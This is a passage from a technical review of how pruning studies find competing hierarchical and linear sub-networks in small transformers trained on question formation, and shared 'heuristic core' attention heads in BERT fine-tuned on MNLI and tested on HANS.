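DuSell and Cotterell found that, on English questions, small standard transformers gave the hierarchical first word an average probability of 64.5% and the linear first word 35.5%. The models gave the whole hierarchical question an average of 0.5% and the whole linear question 11.2%, so about 88% of the probability went to questions that neither rule produces.

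These were ordinary trained models, much smaller than those of Ahuja and colleagues, so the figures don't carry over to a Gen-prune sub-network. But they do limit what we can conclude from its score of 100%. The sub-network contains enough of the model to choose the main clause's auxiliary, but the score doesn't show whether it could finish the question.

### What a score of 0% leaves open

A score of 0% needs to be interpreted even more carefully, because Train\Gen-prune rewards any wrong word. On "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", a sub-network that answered "do" or "don't" would score as well in the search as one that gave the linear answer, "doesn't".

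In-distribution accuracy is less useful here than it was with the last-auxiliary rule. A score of 100% on familiar sentences rules out a broken sub-network, but not one that moves the first auxiliary on those sentences and outputs something else when the subject has a relative clause.

In ordinary English models, a very low score usually indicates the linear rule. The two first-word probabilities that DuSell and Cotterell report for their English models sum to 100%, so nearly every wrong word was the first auxiliary. This doesn't hold for every model, though. McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that the simplest of their recurrent networks often chose an auxiliary that was not in the statement.

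German question formation gives a clearer example. The standard transformers of DuSell and Cotterell gave the hierarchical first word a probability of 87% and the linear one only 0.3%, with the remaining 13% or so going to other words. Someone who looked only at the hierarchical score and attributed every error to the linear rule would greatly overestimate how much these models follow that rule. Nobody had selected these models for their errors, whereas Train\Gen-prune selects for errors directly.

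A model can also follow one rule on familiar data and a different one elsewhere. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. In the training data, every true string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nests them properly, while every false string has unequal numbers and bad nesting. The test strings, such as ")(", have equal numbers but bad nesting. A model that only counts brackets scores 0% on them, and a model that checks the nesting scores 100%.

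Some of the one-layer models scored about 55% by following a third rule rather than a mixture of the two. Li and colleagues had not planned for this rule and found it by examining the individual answers. These models answered "true" if a string began with an opening bracket and "false" if it began with a closing one. About 55% of the test strings begin with a closing bracket, which accounts for the score.

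The same models did not use this rule on familiar strings, where it would have got half of the false ones wrong. So we can't infer what a model does on unfamiliar data from its in-distribution score. Calling the Train\Gen-prune sub-network linear assumes that it follows a single rule on both sets of sentences. That is plausible, but the two scores don't establish it.

Even if the sub-network's wrong words all turned out to be the first auxiliary of the statement, it might not be using the linear rule. After McCoy and colleagues' filtering, each test sentence pairs "does" with "doesn't" or "do" with "don't", so the linear answer is always the correct answer with its negation switched.

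A sub-network could then give the linear answer every time by finding the main clause's auxiliary and reversing its negation. This would be strange for a model to learn in ordinary training, but less so for a sub-network that a search selected because it gets these sentences wrong. Sentences with the same auxiliary twice, which McCoy and colleagues left out, would test for it. Given "My walrus who does sing does move", the linear rule still gives "does", while the reversing rule gives "doesn't".

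A more direct remedy would be to reward the linear answer itself, by marking the first auxiliary as correct in 100 generalisation sentences and searching for a sub-network that produces it. Ahuja and colleagues did the equivalent for tense reinflection, although for a different reason.

### Tense reinflection and simple agreement

In tense reinflection, the model turns "my zebra by the yaks swam" into "my zebra by the yaks swims". Ahuja and colleagues used models with four layers of eight heads for this task, so the mask has 32 gates. They scored the main verb, which comes late in the output, in a sentence the model generated itself, so the sub-network had to be able to produce the whole sentence. They therefore changed the pruning loss to cover every word of the output.

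With this loss, the original Train\Gen-prune became highly unstable. This may be because the search rewards a high loss on the whole sentence, which it can achieve by making any word unlikely, including "zebra" or "the", which both rules would copy unchanged. Most of the reward for errors then has nothing to do with the choice between "swims" and "swim".

To give the search a specific target, Ahuja and colleagues took 1% of the generalisation set and changed each main verb to agree with the most recent noun. The example above becomes "my zebra by the yaks swim". The search then lowers the loss on these altered sentences, instead of raising it on the correct ones as before, so a sub-network can do well only by producing the linear rule's answer.

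This fixes the problem in question formation, where any wrong word would satisfy the search. It also removes the unlimited reward for confident errors, because neither part of the objective can fall below zero when the search is for right answers.

Ahuja and colleagues kept the original three procedures for simple agreement, which needed no such change, and computed the loss on the main verb alone. Unexplained errors are also much less of a problem here, because the test compares only two verb forms and the wrong one is the linear rule's answer.

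On both tasks, the searches found some sub-networks that score as the hierarchical rule would and others that score as the linear rule would, so the result is not limited to questions or auxiliaries. The evidence that the linear sub-network follows the linear rule is stronger for tense reinflection than for question formation. The hierarchical sub-networks also have a weakness.

### The first-noun shortcut

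In these sentences, the subject of the main verb is always the first noun. A model can therefore get every main verb right by making it agree with the first noun, without using phrase structure. For "my zebra by the yaks", this rule gives "swims", which agrees with "zebra".

We can't detect this shortcut from in-distribution accuracy, as we could the last-auxiliary rule. The nouns in each ambiguous training sentence are either all singular or all plural, so agreeing with the first noun, the most recent noun or the true subject gives the same verb. The first-noun rule and the hierarchical rule both score 100% on familiar sentences and on the generalisation set.

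Ahuja and colleagues raise this possibility for a different set of models in an appendix. Sequence-to-sequence training had mostly failed to produce hierarchical generalisation, but on tense reinflection it did nearly as well as language modelling. They suspected that the sequence-to-sequence models were using the first noun, and compared them with the language models in two ways.

One comparison measured how closely each transformer's computation resembled that of a tree-structured network. The resemblance grew during training for the language model but stayed low throughout for the sequence-to-sequence model. The other comparison used simple classifiers trained to recover each word's grammatical category, such as singular noun, from a model's final-layer vectors. The classifiers were right 99% of the time for the language model and 50% for the sequence-to-sequence model.

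So two models with similar scores on the same test differed greatly internally. This is good evidence that high generalisation accuracy on tense reinflection need not come from the hierarchical rule. It is weaker evidence for the first-noun rule in particular, because neither comparison tests which noun the verb agrees with, and a model that used the first noun would still need information about whether that noun was singular. Ahuja and colleagues say only that the sequence-to-sequence model might not be generalising hierarchically.

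The language models do well in these comparisons, and they are the ones that Ahuja and colleagues pruned. But part of a model need not behave like the whole. Gen-prune rewards correct main verbs and penalises every open gate. If a language model contains both heads that track the first noun and heads that work out the subject, the search will favour whichever set gets the verbs right with fewer open gates, which could easily be the first-noun shortcut.

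A better test uses verbs inside the subject. In "the zebra that the yaks chase swims", the main verb agrees with the first noun, but "chase" agrees with "yaks". A first-noun rule would give "chases". In experiments comparing types of grammar, Ahuja and colleagues scored transformers trained on simple agreement by whether they got every verb in a sentence right. Always agreeing with the first noun scores 33%, and the transformers did substantially better.

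They ran this test on full models trained on a more varied set of sentences. Running it on a Gen-prune sub-network would need no further training, only sentences with a second verb in the right place. A score near 33% would suggest the shortcut, and a score near 100% would rule it out.

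## How training data and training time shape the sub-networks

The three searches so far were run on a model only at step 15,000 of its training. Ahuja and colleagues also saved a copy of the model every 1,000 steps and ran all three searches on each copy. The resulting timeline shows when each rule can first be found and whether it is still there at the end of training.

### The sub-networks over time

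From about step 6,000, Train\Gen-prune found the linear sub-network, which scored 100% on familiar sentences and 0% on sentences where the rules disagree. From about step 9,000, Gen-prune found a sub-network that scored 100% on the sentences where the rules disagree, although the full model's generalisation accuracy was only 5% at that point.

Pruning could find both sub-networks early in training. By step 9,000 the model had processed about 72,000 examples and had not yet finished its first pass through the training set. Pruning could still find both when training ended at step 300,000. The only irregularities were brief spikes in the first third of training, when the Train\Gen-prune sub-network scored above 0%. Ahuja and colleagues also found that the two sub-networks coexisted on tense reinflection and simple agreement.

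Early in training, the full model almost never gives the hierarchical answer, so it is surprising that it contains a hierarchical sub-network. Late in training, the full model mostly follows the hierarchical rule, so a hierarchical sub-network is expected. It is much more surprising that switching off some of the model's heads still produces a sub-network that gets these sentences wrong every time.

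Between steps 6,000 and 9,000, the model already contained a sub-network with perfect accuracy on familiar sentences, so its weights were good enough for the task. But Gen-prune could not find a mask that scored 100% on unfamiliar sentences. This also suggests that the search cannot assemble hierarchical answers from the parts of just any competent model. If it could, it should have succeeded by step 6,000.

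Even so, the model may not have fully learned the hierarchical rule by step 9,000. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 67. They took a network that had memorised its training pairs but did poorly on new ones, froze its weights, and trained a mask to select which individual weights to keep. Accuracy on new pairs rose to 92% on average. Perhaps the network already contained a general method of addition that its other weights obscured. But training the mask meant choosing among tens of thousands of weights, and this may have completed the learning.

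A search over a mask of 48 gates has far less room to do this. Still, the weights at step 9,000 may have contained most of the parts of the hierarchical rule, and the 100 sentences Gen-prune used may have supplied the information about how to combine them.

The timeline also helps explain why generalisation accuracy can swing while accuracy on familiar sentences stays perfect. In Ahuja and colleagues' runs, the full model's generalisation accuracy was noisy, while the two pruned sub-networks scored a steady 100% and 0% for most of training. We would expect this if the model holds both rules and only the balance between them changes. However, the search for each sub-network started afresh at every checkpoint, so the steady scores don't show that it found the same heads each time.

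### Taking the ambiguity away

Ahuja and colleagues suspected that the model kept both rules because nothing in its training data distinguished them. To test this, they trained a new model on the 100,000 ambiguous examples plus 10,000 that fit only the hierarchical rule. Within a few thousand steps, the full model scored 100% on the generalisation set, and its score stayed there without the usual noise.

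Train\Gen-prune found no linear sub-network in this model at any point in training. In case the search was badly tuned, Ahuja and colleagues tried 128 combinations of learning rate, penalty weight and number of pruning steps. The lowest generalisation accuracy they reached was 25%, which is chance level.

The search for wrong answers got stuck at 25% accuracy, which is about what a broken model would score by chance if it always output "does". To be wrong every time, a sub-network has to use information about the sentence, either to work out the correct auxiliary and avoid it or to pick another one that is reliably wrong, such as the first. No mask the search tried did either.

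Adding 10,000 examples that fit only the linear rule had the opposite effect. The full model's generalisation accuracy settled at 0% after a few thousand steps, and Gen-prune found no sub-network that scored 100% on both familiar and unfamiliar sentences.

These failures are stronger evidence than the original discoveries. Finding a linear sub-network in one model shows only that some mask can produce that behaviour from that model's weights. Any model that forms questions well presumably has heads that locate auxiliaries, and the right mask might combine them into a linear sub-network whatever rule the model had learned. The searches on untrained networks don't rule this out, because those networks have no such heads.

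The model trained with disambiguating examples has the same design as the original model and also forms questions well, and ten-elevenths of its training examples are the same. If pruning could extract a linear sub-network from any competent model, it should have extracted one here, but it didn't. So the sub-networks that pruning finds depend on what the training data left ambiguous as well as on the search.

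This comparison also eases the worry that Train\Gen-prune accepts any wrong word. For example, a sub-network could score 0% by finding the main clause's auxiliary and reversing its negation. A model that always picks the right auxiliary should be a good place to find such a sub-network, but the search never found one there. The 0% sub-network in the ambiguous model therefore probably relies on something that only the ambiguous model learned, and the obvious candidate is the linear rule.

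A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. Ahuja and colleagues take the result as a strong sign that the linear sub-network never formed, but their search used 128 settings of one optimiser and could not try all 281 trillion masks. The model could also do some linear computation in heads that the hierarchical rule needs, and then no mask over whole heads would isolate it.

If the training data used for pruning included the 10,000 new examples, Train\Gen-prune was rewarding both right and wrong answers on the same kind of sentence. This probably didn't decide the outcome, because the new examples would have been a small part of the training loss, while the reward for errors had full weight. Gen-prune's failure in the experiment with added linear examples is the clearer of the two results, because Gen-prune uses no training data and so avoids this problem.

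### Models with more or fewer heads

Ahuja and colleagues repeated the timeline analysis with models that had 16, 4 or 1 heads per layer instead of 8. With 16 or 4 heads, both sub-networks again appeared early and lasted throughout training. With one head per layer, neither Gen-prune nor Train\Gen-prune found its sub-network, on average over five seeds.

Without pruning, the one-head models had an average generalisation accuracy of about 70%, compared with 60% for the models with four heads per layer. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a model may need enough heads to develop separate sub-networks, but they do not establish what the one-head models are doing.

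The gates may be too coarse. A six-layer model with four heads per layer has 24 gates and about 17 million possible masks. With one head per layer, it has 6 gates and 64 masks, and closing a gate removes a layer's entire attention step. If a single head contributes to both rules, no mask can separate them. Pruning would then fail because the gates act on whole heads, and the model could still contain both rules.

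Sixty-four masks are few enough to test one by one without an optimiser, which would show whether the searches had missed anything. For instance, if one of the five models scored 100% without pruning, the mask that leaves all six gates open would already meet the standard for a hierarchical sub-network, so if Gen-prune failed on that model, the search would be at fault. To find out whether a one-head model contains both rules, researchers would need to mask smaller parts, such as the individual numbers in a head's output.

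### When one solution displaces another

Ahuja and colleagues describe the two sub-networks as competing throughout training. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023), an earlier pruning study that influenced their work, also describes a competition, but with a different outcome.

Merrill and colleagues trained small networks on sparse parity. The input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of three of them. The network must learn from 1,000 examples which three to multiply. It had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and no attention heads. It soon fitted the training examples, but its accuracy on new ones stayed near chance until much later, when it jumped to 100%.

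Without training any gates, they ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights, removed those with the smallest weights first, and kept the smallest group that still gave the same answers as the full network. Because the answers had to match, this method could not have found a rule that the full network doesn't follow, whereas Gen-prune did.

The number of neurons needed fell by orders of magnitude when accuracy on new examples jumped. In five runs, the surviving sub-networks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. A network can compute the product of three numbers, each 1 or −1, with eight neurons, one for each possible combination. Merrill and colleagues also worked out a six-neuron solution, and they suggest, based only on the neuron counts, that the trained networks use something like these two. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the networks learned it.

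Merrill and colleagues then traced the surviving neurons back through training. Until shortly before the jump, their weights were about the same size as those of the other neurons. Their weights then grew quickly, while those of most other neurons shrank towards zero. After the jump, the few surviving neurons alone could reproduce the full network's predictions, and the rest of the network no longer could.

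In both studies, "competition" means that two sets of parts feed the same output, and the full model's answer depends on which set has more influence. In the parity network, little of the dense solution remained after the sparse one displaced it, but in the question-formation models, pruning could still find the linear sub-network at the end of training.

The evidence for competition also differs. Merrill and colleagues measured how the weights and predictions of one fixed set of neurons changed. Ahuja and colleagues ran a new search at each checkpoint, and a search can switch off whatever opposes the linear rule. It might therefore find a linear sub-network even if those heads had almost no influence left in the full model, so coexistence shows only that the parts are still usable.

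The dense solution likely disappeared in part because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Once the parity network fitted its training examples, the penalty could keep shrinking any neuron unnecessary for producing the answers. Merrill and colleagues attribute the loss of neurons directly to weight decay.

Weight decay also seems to matter in the bracket classifiers of Li and colleagues. All the one-layer models trained with weight decay classified unfamiliar strings by counting brackets, but some of those trained without it used the first bracket instead. Among models trained without weight decay, those that ended up counting often went through a phase in which their scores on unfamiliar strings matched the first-bracket rule. Li and colleagues suspect that this rule comes from a vestigial circuit, a mechanism that was useful early in training and that the model later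 suppresses on familiar data only. The linear sub-network in a question-formation model could also be a vestigial circuit. Repeating the timeline with different amounts of weight decay would test this.

Later work suggests that the parity result depends on more than having fewer parts. Minegishi and colleagues took a mask from an addition network that had learned to generalise, reset the surviving weights to their values before training, and trained them again. This time, accuracy on new pairs rose almost as soon as accuracy on the training pairs. Networks that other methods had pruned to the same sparsity did worse than the unpruned network, so it matters which weights remain as well as how many. Sub-networks also do not always shrink as a model generalises better. In fine-tuned BERT, the set of heads the model needs grows instead.

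### How the training mixture favours a rule

Disambiguating examples show the model directly which auxiliary to move, but other training sentences can also influence its choice. Qin and colleagues kept the question examples fixed and changed only the sentences that the model had to copy, which were of two types. In a centre-embedded sentence, a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move." In a right-branching sentence, any such clause comes after the verb, as in "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait."

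A language model learns to predict every word, including the words of sentences it only copies. In a right-branching sentence, each subject comes just before its auxiliary, so nearby words are enough to predict the auxiliary's form. In a centre-embedded sentence, the model has to keep track of the main subject while it processes another clause. Qin and colleagues argue that phrase structure is the more efficient way to do this, and that models trained on centre-embedded sentences then use it for questions too.

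They trained 50 models on each of five mixtures, and small changes at either end had large effects:

| Copied sentences | Typical result on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| All centre-embedded | Strong preference for the hierarchical rule |
| 99% centre-embedded, 1% right-branching | Hierarchical rule much less likely |
| 1% centre-embedded, 99% right-branching | Linear rule, with 0% accuracy across runs |
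| All right-branching | Neither rule, with accuracy near 25% |

The last two rows are the strangest. Adding 500 centre-embedded sentences to 49,500 right-branching ones moves the model from guessing to consistently following the linear rule, rather than the hierarchical one. A model trained without relative clauses on the subject may have no settled way of handling them, so a few examples could be enough for it to apply the rule it already uses elsewhere.

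Qin and colleagues also measured stability as the average change in generalisation accuracy between consecutive checkpoints, 2,000 steps apart. For every mixture, stable runs ended at either 0% or 100% accuracy, while runs that ended in between were still fluctuating. Runs were more often unstable when the mixture contained substantial amounts of both sentence types than when one type dominated.

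On the original data, generalisation accuracy in every run reached 0% once the training loss had levelled off, and only later began to rise. This agrees with the pruning timeline, in which the linear sub-network appears before the hierarchical one.

The training mixture affects how likely a model is to learn each rule, but does not always determine which one it learns. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 copies of the model on each mixture for 600,000 steps, twice as long as Qin and colleagues. When the share of centre-embedded sentences reached 10%, average generalisation accuracy jumped from near 0% to about 80%, though most models scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. Even when all the sentences to copy were centre-embedded, some models followed the linear rule.

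The variety of the copied sentences matters as well as their type. Qin and colleagues counted the different syntax trees among them, ignoring the words. When all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, the results depended on this count. With fewer than 5 trees, training was stable but the models didn't settle on either rule. With 5 to 20, accuracy fluctuated and different seeds gave different results. With 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

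The models trained on data with very little variety learned patterns narrower than a general rule. Those trained to copy a single type of centre-embedded sentence gave hierarchical answers for sentences with that structure or a similar one, but scored about 25% on very different structures. Such a model may contain neither a hierarchical nor a linear sub-network, so looking for both could be misleading. A search that used only familiar structures might return a sub-network that looks hierarchical but fails on other structures.

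Qin and colleagues did not prune their models, so it is unclear what happens to the losing rule when a run becomes stable. It may disappear, or it may survive with too little influence to change any answers. Running Gen-prune on a stable model that scores 0% would help distinguish the two. The search failed in the experiment with added linear examples, where the full model also settled at 0%, but that training data contradicted the hierarchical rule, which ambiguous data does not.

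### Is the hierarchical rule simpler?

None of this explains why ambiguous data should so often lead to the hierarchical rule. The explanation that Ahuja and colleagues propose is simplicity: a grammar with phrases may describe whole sentences more compactly. They scored each of their grammars for simple agreement as follows:

log-posterior = log-prior + log-likelihood

The log-prior measures simplicity and falls as a grammar uses more symbols and rules. The log-likelihood measures fit and is higher when the grammar gives more probability to the sentences that occur. Their sum, the log-posterior (leaving out a constant shared by all the grammars), ranks the grammars by how probable each is given the data. The data are sentence types, such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb", so the choice of words doesn't affect the scores.

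Ahuja and colleagues scored a hierarchical grammar, a linear grammar and two extreme ones. The first extreme grammar lists every sentence type. The second, called a one-state grammar, lets any category of word follow any other.

| Grammar | Log-prior, 120 types | Log-likelihood, 120 types | Log-posterior, 120 types | Log-posterior, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
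| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of sentence types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

On 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar scores better overall. The linear grammar fits the data better by 23 points but scores 252 points worse on simplicity. It needs 63 rules, compared with 38 for the hierarchical grammar. A hierarchical grammar can describe a noun phrase once and use that description for both subjects and objects, while a grammar that builds sentences strictly from left to right has to repeat much of it for each.

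Part of the hierarchical grammar's lead comes from how Ahuja and colleagues built the grammars. They first wrote the grammars by hand, then used an algorithm to merge redundant symbols. This shrank the gap from 229 points to 67, with scores of −984 for the hierarchical grammar and −1051 for the linear one. The hierarchical grammar still scored higher, and it did so under all 49 combinations of settings they tried for the complexity penalty.

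The corpus with 12 sentence types is harder to interpret, because transformers trained on it showed no preference for either rule. The hierarchical grammar scores −203 on this corpus and the linear one −220, so comparing only those two would have wrongly predicted a preference for the hierarchical rule. The explanation depends on the one-state grammar, which has the best score, −172, and no agreement rule. But a model that worked like this grammar would also choose verbs at random in familiar sentences.

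Merging redundant symbols makes a reduced version of the hierarchical grammar the best one for the small corpus, at −155, narrowly ahead of the reduced linear grammar at −159. This reduced hierarchical grammar no longer enforces the hierarchical rule, and also generates sentences that only the linear rule allows. The result is a better match for transformers with no preference, though it comes from only one corpus.

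The network's depth also matters. On the same 12 types, transformers with two layers followed the linear rule, with main-verb accuracy near 0%, while those with more than four layers showed no preference. The grammar scores cannot explain this difference because they depend only on the corpus.

Qin and colleagues also object that the account doesn't explain why models learn the hierarchical rule later than the linear one, or why two runs on the same data can end with different rules.

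The account also fits poorly with the pruning results. An ideal learner would put almost all its confidence in the hierarchical grammar given a gap of even 67 points in log-posterior. The trained transformers come to favour the hierarchical rule, but they keep a working linear sub-network for more than 290,000 steps after it first appears.

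## Fine-tuned BERT: sub-networks that share a core of heads

Two sub-networks with opposite scores may use entirely different heads, or they may share most of them. In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues investigated which is true of BERT. Unlike the question-formation models, BERT had already learned a great deal about English, because its developers had pretrained it on a large collection of ordinary text. Bhaskar and colleagues then fine-tuned it, meaning they continued to train its weights on examples of one task.

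### Inference and word overlap

Their main task was natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The training data came from MNLI, a dataset that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They showed each premise to a paid worker, who wrote one sentence that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. This produced about 393,000 training pairs. In one pair, the premise "Finally she turned back to him" entails the hypothesis "She turned to him".

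Every word of that hypothesis also appears in the premise, so a model could get the pair right by answering "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen called this shortcut the lexical overlap heuristic in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with another shortcut.

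HANS is a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the hypothesis always reuses the premise's words, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". A model that relies on word overlap scores near 100% on the entailment pairs and near 0% on the rest. Both "neutral" and "contradiction" count as "not entailment", and chance is 50%.

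HANS has fifteen types of pair without entailment. Bhaskar and colleagues concentrated on four that their model handled comparatively well:

| HANS case | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–object swap | The doctor advised the president. | The president advised the doctor. | 86.7% |
| Preposition | The judge by the actor stopped the banker. | The banker stopped the actor. | 73.5% |
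| Clause after "if" | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | 33.0% |
| Clause after a verb | The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted. | The tourists shouted. | 33.4% |

The scores on the first two cases are unusually high for BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies that differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy on the subject–object swap ranged from 0% to 66%. In *UNMASK* (2026), three copies fine-tuned in the ordinary way averaged 9.5% on the lexical overlap pairs without entailment. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore studied a model that generalises much better than most.

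Longer training may be part of the reason. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that BERT's accuracy on MNLI levels off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS keeps rising until about the tenth. They traced the later gains to a small number of training examples. MNLI has 727 non-entailment pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, about 0.2% of the training set, and BERT fits these pairs late. When Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailment pairs with the most word overlap, most pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. So MNLI does contain a few disambiguating examples.

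The copies that generalise and those that don't seem to have settled on distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to know whether a single model also contains different solutions.

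Bhaskar and colleagues ran the same analysis on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The training data, QQP, are pairs of questions from Quora, such as "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?", which mean the same thing. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found that about 80% of the QQP pairs with identical words are paraphrases, so word overlap is a good shortcut here too. They swapped words to make pairs on which this shortcut fails, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" BERT scored over 90% on QQP but only 33% on PAWS. Bhaskar and colleagues used only the PAWS pairs with different meanings, and their model got 14.8% right. Because it generalised so little, the results on this task are weaker evidence than those on MNLI.

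### Twelve prunings of one model

This version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total. Bhaskar and colleagues froze the fine-tuned weights and put a gate on every head and on each layer's feed-forward step, which processes every position separately. A head whose gate was closed contributed its average output, and the loss was lower when the sub-network agreed more closely with the full model. They ran the search with 12 random seeds for each target sparsity. None of the searches removed a feed-forward step, so the sub-networks differ only in their heads.

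At 50% sparsity, all 12 sub-networks came within 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on the "if" case ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. They also differed in which cases they handled better. One scored 50.2% on the "if" case and 19.5% on the subject–object swap, while another scored 18.0% and 41.4%.

The weights are identical in all 12, so these differences come from the search. They probably arise because some heads matter for sentences like those in HANS but hardly affect the answers to ordinary MNLI pairs. The search has to remove half the parts and has little basis for choosing among these heads, so which ones remain is a matter of chance.

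The best score on the "if" case is also well above the full model's 33.0%. Switching off half of the parts improved the model on these sentences, even though the search, unlike Gen-prune, did not reward correct answers on them.

At 70% sparsity, nearly every sub-network failed on almost every case in the table. They still scored 74% to 76% in-distribution, and they did slightly better than the full model on HANS pairs with entailment. This is good evidence that they follow the overlap heuristic, since a broken sub-network would not get those pairs right. But they had lost 7 to 9 points on MNLI, so they no longer closely matched the full model even in-distribution.

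Between these two levels, accuracy on the harder tests fell fairly smoothly as sparsity rose. In a series of searches with three seeds, no sub-network sparser than 30% generalised as well as the full model. This suggests that generalisation depends on many heads that each contribute a little. A compact sub-network that generalises could still exist, because these searches didn't select for generalisation. A search that rewarded correct answers on HANS, as Gen-prune rewards correct questions, might find one.

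### Nine heads in every sub-network

Bhaskar and colleagues then compared the masks and found that nine heads appeared in all 24 sub-networks, 12 at 50% sparsity and 12 at 70%. If each head had a 30% chance of surviving, the expected number in all twelve of the sparser sub-networks would be 144 × 0.3¹², or about 0.00008. The overlap is also unexpected if the model held separate solutions, because sub-networks that partly generalise should then be able to do without the heads that the purely heuristic ones use.

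That comparison is a weak test, because the searches were not random. They all started from the same weights and used the same loss, so they would all keep any head that matters a lot for MNLI, whatever it does. More informatively, the same nine heads appear in the sub-networks that partly generalise and in those that don't generalise at all. The nine also appeared when Bhaskar and colleagues pruned a copy of the model saved just before it began to generalise. The model evidently kept using these heads as it learned more.

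Four of the nine heads mostly attend from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other. In the subject–object swap, for instance, such a head links "doctor" in the premise to "doctor" in the hypothesis, even though the order has changed. Others attend to the previous or next word, or to the marker that separates the two sentences. The heads in later layers are harder to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues named the nine heads the heuristic core because these patterns are simple and the heads do not generalise by themselves.

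On QQP, eight heads appeared in every sub-network, and five of them are also in the MNLI core. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads may have detected repeated words even before fine-tuning, but did not test this.

Some of the shared heads may instead be ones BERT needs for almost any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that six tasks share 17 components in Llama-3.2-3B, of which 14 are feed-forward blocks and three are attention heads. One of those heads gave 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the body of the prompt, so it is unlikely to do anything specific to a task. The BERT heads that attend to the separator could be similarly general. The four that match repeated words are much better candidates for implementing a heuristic.

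### More heads as the model generalises

Bhaskar and colleagues also measured the model's effective size during fine-tuning, which is the size of the smallest sub-network whose accuracy on a given test is within 3 points of the full model's. They pruned saved copies of the model to 5%, 10%, 15% and so on, averaged the accuracy over three seeds, and took the sparsest level that was still within 3 points.

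The effective size stayed roughly constant on MNLI but rose steeply on HANS as the model learned to generalise. The parity network of Merrill and colleagues instead needed far fewer neurons once it generalised.

Part of the rise comes from how effective size is measured. Early in fine-tuning, the full model answers "entailment" to nearly every HANS pair, so it scores near 0% on the pairs where that answer is wrong. A small heuristic sub-network does the same, so it counts as a match. Once the full model scores 86.7%, a matching sub-network has to score at least 83.7%, so it must contain whatever part of the model makes it generalise. The effective size could have stayed small only if that part were as compact as the heuristic. The result is therefore good evidence that a compact solution does not take over as it does in the parity network, but it does not show how the additional heads work.

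A model can also spread one computation over more parts than it needs. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* describes networks trained on modular addition that first form a compact solution and later spread it over many redundant copies. This probably isn't what happened in BERT, because a search for the smallest sub-network could remove redundant copies.

Whether using more parts of a network helps it generalise can depend on the task. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort numbers. Depending on their starting weights, the models either used both attention layers or needed only the first. Only those that used both could sort longer lists than they had seen in training. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, models that needed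 only one attention layer generalised better.

### Removing core heads from the full model

A head's presence in every sub-network doesn't show what it contributes to the full model, so Bhaskar and colleagues removed the core heads from the full model one at a time. Removing a core head should raise accuracy on HANS if the core counteracts a separate, generalising solution by making the model more likely to predict "entailment" whenever words overlap. It should lower accuracy if the generalising heads use what the core computes.

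| Removed from the full model | MNLI | Subject–object swap | Preposition | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 58.6% | 28.5% | 23.6% |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 23.0% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
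| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0% | 88.3% | 76.5% | 37.6% | 34.1% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 72.2% | 41.1% | 38.7% |
| The heads above from layers 2, 3 and 4 together | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 4.7% |

Removing head 0 of layer 4 lowered accuracy on the subject–object swap from 86.7% to 45.4% but barely changed accuracy on MNLI. Removing three early heads together lowered swap accuracy to 3.6% and MNLI accuracy by about 3 points. Removing a head outside the core changed each score by less than one point on average, although a few of these heads could have larger effects.

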